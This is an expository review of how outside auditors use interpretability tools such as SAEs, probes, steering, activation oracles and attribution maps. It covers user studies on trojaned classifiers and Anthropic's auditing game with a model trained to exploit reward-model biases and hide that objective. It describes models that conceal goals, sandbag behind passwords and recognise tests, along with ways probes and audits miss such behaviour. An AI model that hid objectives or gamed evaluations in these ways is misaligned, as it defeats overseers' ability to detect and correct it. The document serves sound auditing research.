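# Interpretability tools in the hands of auditors who did not build them

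## What an auditor has to do with an interpretability tool

An interpretability tool is a method for reading or altering the internal workings of an AI model. Researchers developed these tools because language models learn their behaviour from training data, and nobody writes out the rules they end up following. One use for the tools is auditing. The AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an alignment audit, which is a systematic investigation of a model's tendencies, including hidden goals. An auditor is a person, team or AI agent that investigates a model it did not train for undesired behaviour or objectives. This model is called the target model.

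The people who build an interpretability tool usually first show that it works when they use it themselves. They know its quirks and often know what is wrong with the model they test it on. An auditor may know neither, but still has to turn the tool's output into a claim about the model that other people will accept.

### Hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not admit to when asked. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a model with a hidden objective, copying one that four human teams had investigated earlier that year. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the automated scorers that grade a language model's answers during training. Then they trained it to exploit those biases, for instance by adding film recommendations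 or needless decimal places, and finally to conceal that it was doing so. Before the last stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to describe its objective. Afterwards the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator already knew the objective. In one transcript, the model answered "What is your hidden goal?" by denying any hidden agenda, but the same reply said that July has "31.0 days", using the kind of needless decimal place it had been trained to add.

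Behavioural tests can miss a flaw that appears only under conditions the auditor does not think to create. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, worked with models that score badly on an exam unless the prompt contains a particular password. A model may also behave well because it has recognised the test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for internal signs of such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. They found them in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's written text never mentioned a test. Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognised a test, and the researchers recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations with each other.

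In an invented case, a shop that sells household appliances puts a repair assistant on its website. Somebody has trained the assistant to talk owners into buying a new machine whenever theirs is more than five years old. If a customer asks about its goals, it answers that its goal is to help people fix things. Most test questions do not mention the machine's age, and the assistant gives sound repair advice on those. The shop hires an auditor.

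### What goes into each tool and what comes out

A black-box tool uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The simplest is a chat window. Others give the model unusual inputs. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The output is ordinary text, and the auditor must judge whether an odd continuation reflects the model's training or only the odd prompt.

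A white-box tool reads or changes a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, or its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text or images. A language model splits text into tokens, roughly words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. The tools below differ mainly in how they turn these lists into something a person can read.

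A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents an activation as a few active features out of many, each with a strength and a label such as "cooking" or "legal language". A person or a language model guesses the label from texts on which the feature is active. In the model with the reward-model biases, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model recommended films, quoted country populations or added stray decimals. In the original model, the same feature was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who saw this feature would have to work out what those uses had in common, and the researchers do not know whether finding it would have helped an audit team.

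The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and turns it into probabilities for the next word, using the step that the model normally applies only to its last activation. The output is a ranked list of words for each position in the text. The words don't form a sentence and come with no explanation, so the auditor has to guess what connects them.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations to recognise one property, such as deception. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a score. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection. To set the weights, the probe's maker needs labelled examples, such as activations from a model instructed to be honest and from the same model instructed to lie. These examples determine what the probe detects. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues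 (2026) found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed. They also describe probes that flagged honest replies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related ambiguity. If the model gave the answer it was supposed to give in every training example, and that answer was always true, the examples cannot show whether the probe detects truth or compliance.

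Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. The auditor takes a direction *v*, often the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and adds a multiple of it to the activation *h* while the model writes, giving *h* + α*v*. The auditor then compares the steered reply with the normal one and has to work out whether any difference reveals something about the original model or was produced by the steering itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty and often got confessions to misbehaviour that the models did not have.

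An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. The auditor supplies activations and a question in plain English and receives an answer in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the target's base model on about a million examples in which it had to use activations alone to answer questions about a system prompt, classify texts, or predict neighbouring words. In their demonstration, a model gives hints towards the word "tree" without ever using it, and the oracle names the word. But the oracle was not trained to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses when its confidence is low. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the questions shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. *When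 Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that an oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present in the activations.

An auditor can use a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) without asking it a question. An NLA consists of two models. The first describes an activation in a few short passages of text, and the second rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations, so the text carries a good deal of information. But it also contains invented details. For example, the description of an activation from a passage about Korean historical records might name a chronicle that isn't in the passage. The researchers advise reading for themes and putting more trust in claims that recur over several tokens.

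### From tool to finding

The auditor of the repair assistant has chat access and an SAE. The auditor first has to choose inputs, because the tool shows only what happens on the text it receives. The auditor writes 50 repair questions, and 12 of them happen to give the machine's age. If none of them had, the audit might have ended there.

An auditor also has to make choices when running the tool, such as which layer and which tokens to read, and these can determine the outcome. On one model with a hidden objective, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got descriptions that mentioned the objective from an NLA trained just before the middle layer, but none from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model.

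For the repair assistant, the SAE returns dozens of active features per token. Most have labels like "plumbing" or "polite advice". One, labelled "sales copy", is active in nine of the 50 replies.

At least three hypotheses fit. The assistant may be promoting a particular brand. It may be pushing people to replace machines that they could repair. Or nothing may be wrong, and the feature is active because washing machines often appear in advertisements. The SAE's output does not distinguish between these, so the auditor tests the model with 40 pairs of questions about a blocked filter, a fault that costs nothing to fix. The questions in each pair differ only in whether the machine is three or nine years old. The assistant recommends a new machine in 2 of the 40 replies about three-year-old machines and in 29 of the 40 about nine-year-old ones, and it names no brand. An unrelated assistant,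 given the same 80 questions, recommends replacement three times.

In one real audit, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions referred to deception at the answer but not before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. They then used a separate method, which traces how features contribute to an output, to confirm that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool.

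The auditor then has to decide, and often expresses the decision as a probability. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditor judged five models and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models. In the repair case, the counts leave little doubt about the behaviour. It is harder to decide whether to call it an objective, because an assistant trained on too many advertisements might do the same thing.

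Last, the auditor has to convince somebody else of the finding. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a referee scored how legible the evidence was, and an accusation needed at least 4 points out of 7 to count towards a win. The repair auditor would do well to open the report with the figures 29 and 2, which the shop can reproduce in an afternoon, and to mention the "sales copy" feature as the reason for looking.

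### Uplift, planted flaws and false alarms

The auditor might have found the habit by chatting. To credit the tool, one needs a comparison, and the usual measure is uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate of the same kind of auditor without it

Suppose 20 auditors of similar skill examine the repair assistant. Ten have only the chat window, and four of them find the flaw. The other ten also have the SAE, and seven of them find it. The uplift is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, or 30 percentage points. With groups this small, the gap could be due to chance. If the same 11 people would have succeeded with or without the SAE, a random split into two groups of ten would still produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, more than a third of the time. Uplift can also be negative. AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) reports that an AI auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone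 and 22.3% with honesty steering added, an uplift of −13.2 points.

We can only calculate an auditor's success rate if we know what flaws the model has. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model, so if an auditor reports nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a flaw. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that others can test detection methods on them. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023) argues that, because a model skilled at deception would escape detection, researchers cannot tell whether their methods work unless they start with models they know to be deceptive.

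In an auditing game, a red team prepares the models and a blue team investigates them without knowing what the red team did. Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) gives an early description, in which one researcher alters an image classifier so that, say, pictures containing both a dog and a cat are classified as rifles, and another has to diagnose the change using only interpretability tools. The correct answer is known because the red team planted the change, but this also makes the exercise somewhat artificial. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted the same quirks by different training methods and matched the models for how strongly they showed each quirk. The tools' success still depended heavily on which training method was used.

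An auditor has to avoid false alarms as well as find flaws, because an auditor who reported every model as flawed would never miss a flawed one. A false alarm is a harmless model, or a harmless trait, reported as a flaw. A study must include harmless models to count the first kind. Taylor and colleagues let their red team add decoys, including harmless models with odd habits such as using double negatives, to penalize a blue team that reported flaws too readily.

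False alarms matter just as much for automatic detectors. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a linear probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one about 98% of the time. The probe caught 56.8% of the cases when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. A detector that flagged 57% of deceptive conversations and 2% of honest ones would raise about 25 flags in 1,000 conversations of which ten were deceptive, and about 20 of those flags would be false. Other probes perform better under strict limits. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each AI agent flagged more of the steps after misbehaviour began than a separate language model acting as monitor did.

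### Three senses of "did not build"

An auditor can be an outsider in three ways. They may not have trained the target model, so they do not know in advance what the audit should find. They may not have built the tool, so they have to learn from instructions or experience which settings work and which outputs to ignore. And they may not work for the developer, which usually affects their access to weights and training data, and also removes an employee's stake in the verdict.

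A study can satisfy some of these senses and not others. The auditor in the study by Treutlein and colleagues did not know which of the five models were saboteurs, but he was an Anthropic researcher who plays a similar part in the company's real audits, and he worked with Anthropic's own auditing agent on variants of an Anthropic model. Most studies satisfy only the first sense, which is that the auditors did not train the target model. Each later section states which senses apply.

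## User studies of people looking for flaws with explanation tools

The participants in the early user studies were mostly crowd workers, students and data scientists, who were outsiders in all three senses. Most of these studies appeared between 2018 and 2024, before the current tools for language models. They used image classifiers or models that make predictions from tables of data.

Two kinds of tool recur in these studies. An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For an image, the result is a heat map laid over the pixels. A feature-synthesis method creates new images that push the model towards a chosen output, so that a person can see what the model responds to.

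The tasks differed more than the tools did. Some participants only had to recognise a flaw, by picking it from a short list or checking for a kind the researchers had described. Others had to discover a flaw that nobody had mentioned. The auditor of the repair assistant had this harder task, because there was no list of bad habits to choose from.

### Picking a planted trigger from eight options

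A trojan is a hidden rule, planted in a model, that makes a particular trigger in the input produce an unrelated output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They did this by altering or relabelling a small share of the training images, one in 3,000 for most triggers.

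Four of the twelve triggers were patches. With a smiley emoji pasted into it, a photograph was labeled "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Another four were styles. For example, the network always labeled a picture "ice cream" if it had been redrawn with the texture of elephant skin. The last four were ordinary objects in the photograph. A fork changed the label to "cicada", though only 30.8% of the time. The network's accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a routine accuracy test would have given little hint of the trojans.

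Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods without human participants. They gave each method images containing a trigger patch and measured how well the heat map matched the patch's true position. They compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the prediction changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The test was also easier than a real audit, where the auditor would first have to find an image containing the trigger.

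Feature synthesis does not need such an image, so it suits an auditor who does not know what the trigger is. Casper and colleagues tested nine of these methods on people, seven from earlier work and two of their own. They recruited 1,000 contractors and gave each of ten surveys to 100 of them. Nine surveys covered one method each, and the tenth combined all nine.

For each trojan, participants saw ten synthesised images and chose which of eight options the images most resembled. One option was the real trigger, and the researchers chose the other seven to resemble it in appearance or meaning. An extra question with an obvious answer screened out inattentive participants. Participants did not run the tools themselves; the researchers generated 100 images with each method and kept the ten that scored best on that method's own measure.

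| Method | How it makes the images | Result with human participants |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Searches for a compact pattern that produces the target class | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier version | Builds an image from waves to excite one neuron | Among the worst, for inner and output neurons |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN version | Has a small network draw an image to excite one neuron | Among the best for the output neuron, weaker for inner neurons |
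| Adversarial patch | Optimises the pixels of a patch that fools the network | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | Uses an image generator, so the patches look more like objects | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Finds natural images that the network represents much as it does the synthetic patches | Among the best |
| All nine together | Shows every method's images | Highest, but not by a statistically significant margin |

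With the best single method, people chose the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger had guessed evenly among the eight options, people truly recognised it in about 42% of cases. Even that may be too high, because Casper and colleagues suspect that some meaningless images happened to look more like the right answer than the wrong ones. For example, TABOR's pictures for the style trojans were essentially noise, but noise can still resemble one texture more than another. The study did not include a group that saw the options without images, which would have measured this effect.

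In general, none of the methods worked for the style trojans. Looking at neurons inside the network helped less than looking at the neuron for the target class. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons usually recognize a trigger together, and that images made for individual inner neurons often show unrelated features. An auditor who reads SAE features similarly has to pick out a few relevant features from many irrelevant ones.

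These results probably also overstate how well the tools work, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response. Casper and colleagues warn that such links may be much easier to find than ordinary bugs.

### The 2024 competition

A contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, used the same network. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe its two challenges in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The first was to produce images or captions that would help crowd workers beat the 49% record on the 12 known trojans. The second was to name the triggers of four secret trojans by any means.

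An entry by Yun and others set a new record in the first challenge. It used an image generator trained to produce patches that fool the network, with a penalty for patches that resembled the target class. Without such a penalty, a tool that searches for images the network labels "goose" will tend to produce geese, which a sound network would also label "goose".

The second challenge was closer to discovery, because entrants had to come up with the answer themselves. They still knew that there were four trojans and that each trigger was a natural object.

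| Entry | Secret triggers named correctly |
|---|---|
| Yun and others, fine-tuned image generator | 4 of 4 |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and others, FEUD | 3 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | 1 of 4 |

One trojan made the network label images containing a carrot as drums, and the guess in the SNAFUE entry was wrongly that the trigger was a barrel. For another, which made the network label potted plants as punching bags, the wrong guess was boxing gloves. Barrels look like drums and boxing gloves are used with punching bags, so the tool had probably found associations that any image classifier would learn.

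Both entries that named all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs converts a word into a direction in the network's activations and measures how strongly the target class responds to that direction. Nicolson did this for a long list of words on both networks and looked for words that produced a strong response only in the trojaned one. An auditor can use this approach only if a clean version of the model exists.

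The competition improved on the earlier results for patches and natural objects. Across the 2023 tests and the contest, several methods helped people find all the triggers of these two types, but not the style triggers. The entrants had not built the model, but they were researchers using methods they had mostly developed themselves. The crowd workers had built neither the model nor the tools, but they only had to choose from a list.

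### Deciding whether a classifier is poisoned

An auditor may not need to identify the trigger if the question is only whether a model has one. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (2020), Sun, Agarwal and Kolter built a tool for this purpose and tested it on 15 people, partly because they doubted that their own results would carry over to other users. Their method relies on a person spotting suspicious regions in an image, and they acknowledged having far more practice with difficult cases than a new user would.

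The tool starts from adversarial examples, which are images altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. For an ordinary classifier these alterations look like meaningless noise, so Sun and colleagues first convert the classifier *f* into a smoother one. They add random noise δ to the image *x*, denoise the result with a network *D*, and take the class that *f*(*D*(*x* + δ)) gives most often over many draws of the noise. Large alterations that fool this smoothed classifier are easier for a person to interpret. If somebody has poisoned the classifier with a coloured patch, the alterations tend to contain blotches of similar colours.

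The user then cuts out a blotch, or makes a patch of the same colour, and pastes it onto other images. If the patch reliably changes the classifier's predictions, the user marks the classifier as poisoned.

The 15 participants had a computing background and basic knowledge of machine learning but were not familiar with this kind of attack. Sun and colleagues divided them into three groups of five. Everyone first saw ten example classifiers with the correct answers and then marked 50 more as poisoned or clean.

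| Group | What participants worked with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed | Altered images from the smoothed classifier, and a panel for testing patches | 89% |
| Unsmoothed | Altered images from the original classifier, and the same panel | 68% |
| Heat maps | Attribution maps on clean images | 52% |

On average, participants got about 45 of the 50 right with the full tool, 34 with the unsmoothed version and 26 with heat maps. If half of the classifiers were poisoned, random guessing would average 25 correct answers.

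Comparing the first two groups is fairer, because both could test their suspicions immediately. Their patches differed in the same way. On poisoned classifiers, the smoothed group's patches changed the answer 97% of the time, compared with 80% for the unsmoothed group's and 8% for patches cut out at random. On clean classifiers, the smoothed group's patches changed the answer only 6% of the time, which helped these participants avoid false alarms.

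The heat-map group had a nearly impossible task because a heat map of a clean image cannot highlight a trigger that is not in the image, and these participants had no panel for testing patches. Their 52% therefore reflects both a poor display and the lack of any way to experiment. Each group also had only five people, so one or two unusually able participants could have shifted an average by several points.

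These participants knew what kind of flaw to look for. All the poisoned classifiers came from the simplest round of a public collection, where the triggers are coloured polygons. Sun and colleagues left out attacks that change the whole image, as a photo filter does, because their tool cannot handle them, the same limitation seen with the style trojans.

*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a related game between two teams. A red team trains two similar models, one on harmless data and one on data that also contains a hidden harmful behaviour. The two models perform almost equally well on harmless data. A blue team of auditors, who know little or nothing about the behaviour, gets both models and has to say which one is compromised.

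On image classifiers, the blue team tried adding random noise to the inputs, comparing the two models' internals directly, using an attribution method called integrated gradients, and running adversarial attacks. With adversarial attacks, it identified the compromised model every time, but only when the red team had given hints. The other strategies had mixed results. Sun and colleagues' participants also did best with adversarial examples. A perfect score over only a few rounds would be weak evidence, however, because a blue team that chose between the two models by tossing a coin would win five rounds in a row about 3% of the time.

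The teams also played some rounds with language models, for which few of the image methods had an equivalent. To audit effectively, the blue team needed hints about the kind of input on which the bad behaviour appeared. With a hint, standard black-box and white-box methods could expose the behaviour. The difficulty was again knowing where to look, a part of the task that multiple-choice surveys remove.

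### Testers who saw the warning and did not act on it

A tool can display the right information without changing what its user decides. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some machine learning experience. Before starting, participants read a short guide to the dog breeds, the task and the interface.

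On each screen, participants saw pictures of dogs from four breeds, the model's label for each picture, and a heat map. They then rated how ready the model was for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The heat maps came from three attribution methods, called Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

One of the models was sound and served as the control. Another had learned a spurious correlation, a pattern in its training data that has no real connection with the task. For example, every beagle in its training pictures stood in front of a canyon and every Great Pyrenees stood in snow, so the model could identify the breed from the background. The other conditions were a model trained on random labels, a model whose last layer the researchers had reset, and a sound model applied to breeds it had never seen.

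| Median rating (1 to 5) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the models with random labels or a reset layer, but mainly because the labels on the screen were wrong. They rarely cited the heat maps. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that nobody needs an explanation tool to find a flaw like the reset layer, since ordinary accuracy figures reveal it.

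The model that relied on backgrounds is the better test, because it can classify images correctly for the wrong reason. In a separate experiment on birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that heat maps highlight the background when a model depends on it. For each type of heat map, most participants said that it did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model.

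The results for Integrated Gradients are worse than the medians suggest. Participants gave the flawed model a mean rating of 3.05 and the sound one 2.81, so a buyer who followed their advice would have slightly preferred the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and it may be due to chance. With the other two methods, participants rated the sound model much higher than the flawed one, at 3.88 against 2.35 for Gradient and 3.77 against 1.98 for SmoothGrad.

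Every participant had heat maps, so the study cannot measure how much the heat maps helped. It also does not show whether people would rely so heavily on labels in a field they knew less about. These labels were easy to check because most people can tell a beagle from a pug.

### Telling people what to look for

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and some of the same collaborators added the missing comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and explicitly told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. They also included a control condition in which participants saw only the model's predictions.

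Participants again rated whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. The study tested three tools. SmoothGrad produces heat maps. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. The third lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

To make sure that the flawed models were really flawed, the researchers defined a score for a signal associated with class *j*:

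spurious score = P(model answers *j* after the signal is added, given that it did not answer *j* before)

The three signals were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. A model counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85 for one of these signals, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

None of the three tools helped participants who had not been warned. Only TCAV helped those who had, and only with signals visible in the image, which excludes the blur. It makes sense that a warning matters most for TCAV, because it reports only on concepts the user thinks to test. Heat maps need no such input, but they did not help even the warned participants.

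Adebayo and colleagues used a computer to compare explanations from flawed and normal models, and their findings help to explain these results. When the images did not contain the signal, the explanations were too similar to reveal the flaw reliably. Heat maps of images that did contain it could highlight the signal even for a normal model that did not rely on it. An auditor using heat maps can therefore miss a real flaw on one set of images and raise a false alarm on another.

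*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a common scale for scoring all types of explanation method on this task. A high score would show that the explanations contain usable information, but people may not act on it. In the 2020 dog-breed study, testers also had usable information on their screens, and some still recommended the flawed model.

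Even a good tool fails if the user never applies it to an input that shows the flaw. Idahl and colleagues criticise earlier studies for showing people only cases that contained the bug. In their example, they removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews used for training, and the model learned to treat the word as a sign of praise. Its accuracy fell to 47.5%, no better than chance, on test sentences with the word, but fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained it.

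An auditor who checked explanations for 20 randomly chosen sentences would have at most a 49% chance of seeing the word "movie" at least once. The chance of seeing it at least twice, the minimum needed to suspect a pattern, is at most about 14%. A study that shows participants only sentences containing "movie" measures how well they read explanations but leaves out the search, which may take most of the effort when a flaw is rare.

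### Over-trust and misreading

Professionals also misread these tools. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how data scientists use two popular explanation packages for models that work on tables of data. The first package, InterpretML, builds a model whose prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each input:

score = *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(education) + *f*₃(hours worked) + …

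The user can plot each curve to see, for instance, how the score changes with age. The second package, SHAP, works on almost any trained model. It divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing the gains of cooperation.

Kaur and colleagues first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They gave each a printed tutorial, a working notebook with one of the two tools, and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the data and the questions. For one problem, they changed the age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, as can happen when software fills in missing values with the average. This produced a conspicuous spike at 38 in the age plot.

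The researchers did not tell participants about the problems, but they asked questions that directed participants to where the problems were. One question, for example, was about the relationship between age and income.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present | 10 |
| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 |
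| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| Same information included twice, as two education columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

The marking was lenient, since any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. General experience could have suggested the two problems that most people noticed, even without the plots. Despite missing so much, participants rated their understanding of the visualisations at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One of them saw the spike at 38, admitted they didn't know the reason for it, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

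Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and widely used. Others used them to explain away something odd they had found. Two, however, more or less gave up on the tool because it did not give them the kind of explanation they wanted.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two tools, and to either real or manipulated explanations. For the manipulated explanations, they swapped the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared as the most important. Participants could read a tutorial but could not explore the data themselves, and saw the results of common commands instead.

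People who saw the scrambled explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they used InterpretML. But they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicions, and no less willing to put the model into use. One participant who saw scrambled explanations did object, writing "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Across all four groups, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as more ready for use than not.

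Many participants did not understand the plots. When Kaur and colleagues asked them to describe the axes, only 5.6% accurately described the score axis in plots that explain a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so in the other two types. Around half did not understand that axis at all, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction. InterpretML users read the plots more accurately than SHAP users, and with less mental effort.

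Every group in both parts of the study used a tool, so Kaur and colleagues cannot tell whether the data scientists would have noticed more or less without one. In another experiment, researchers varied how much of the model people could see and found that seeing more could do harm.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation differed. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The first experiment had a group of about 250 people for each of the four combinations, plus a fifth group of similar size with no model.

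Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after each one. They then judged 12 new ones. The last two were strange, with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model priced them far too high, and nobody warned the participants about this.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not make better use of its advice. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who could not. This last result held in the second experiment, which used lower prices typical of the United States as a whole.

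Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants an additional text that pointed out the unusual layout. Among these participants, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The people in these experiments were non-experts using a model, not auditing it. Still, the result means that auditors cannot assume a white-box tool is harmless when it fails to help. The negative uplift of honesty steering in AuditBench is a similar case with an AI agent as the auditor.

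### Training and the layout of the screen

Participants in these studies had at most a short introduction to the tools. Kaur and colleagues gave them a tutorial, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) gave them a guide to the task and the interface, and Sun and colleagues let them look at ten solved examples. Everyone within a given study had the same preparation, so none of the studies can show how much difference training makes.

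The survey by Kaur and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. People who had worked with machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the plots more accurately. Longer experience and more accurate reading were both associated with less willingness to deploy the model, which was the right response given the planted problems. But the links between experience and doubt were weak, with correlations of −0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model, and the researchers had not planned these analyses. They also describe exceptions. A participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years saw no "red flags" in scrambled explanations.

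The tutorials evidently did not teach people to read the plots, since so few could describe the axes afterwards. The ten solved examples may have worked better for Sun and colleagues' participants, but those participants also had a simple rule to follow and could test each suspicion immediately. Examples alone were not enough, since the heat-map group also saw solved examples and scored 52%.

There is better evidence that the layout of the screen and the order of steps matter. The clearest evidence comes from the text about unusual apartments, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned which participants saw it. In their third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those shown its formula corrected its mistakes better than participants shown the formula in the first two experiments. Other differences between the experiments may have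 contributed to this improvement. Still, audits could easily use the same order by having auditors write down what they expect of a sound model before they open the tool.

A tool's layout can also reduce how much its users have to search. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science graduate students examined image classifiers that base their decisions on separate visual concepts. For each of four combinations of dataset and model type, every student saw the concepts on screen and marked those they considered spurious. The students knew they were looking for spurious concepts and had the candidates in front of them, so they again had to recognize flaws, as did the crowd workers who chose among eight triggers.

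## Human teams looking for one hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a language model and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. Unlike most participants in the user studies, the teams had no list of possible flaws. Three of the four found the model's hidden objective. Marks and colleagues described this auditing game that March in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, and Anthropic later drew on its methods when auditing commercial models of its own.

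The teams were outsiders only in that they had not trained the model. Three of them could read samples of its training data, which an auditor from outside the company might never see.

### How Anthropic made the model

The model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic first trained it to predict text that included invented documents about a fictitious research paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later tested their NLAs on the same model, say the paper was titled *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models* and attributed to a group at the University of Oxford. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training in which a reward model grades the answers. The fictitious paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a preference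 against advising users to see a doctor.

At this point the model had only read about the biases. In the second stage, Anthropic trained it to act on 47 of them, first with examples to imitate and then with reinforcement learning. It held the other five out of this training.

Finally, Anthropic trained the model not to reveal its objective under questioning. This fitted the invented documents, in which one of the biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that acknowledge flaws in RLHF. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that a model aiming for high scores would therefore also avoid admitting that aim.

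### Why the five held-out biases matter

The second stage could have taught the model 47 separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, without any goal behind them. The held-out biases help to distinguish whether the model learned a goal or only the habits.

One of the five was a preference for poems followed by an extra rhyming verse about the poem itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model wrote such verses more often as Anthropic trained it on the other biases. Adding chocolate to a soup and adding a verse about a poem have little in common, except that the invented documents list both as things reward models like. Training on one should strengthen the other if the model has learned a general rule of doing whatever reward models favour, but not if it has learned each habit separately.

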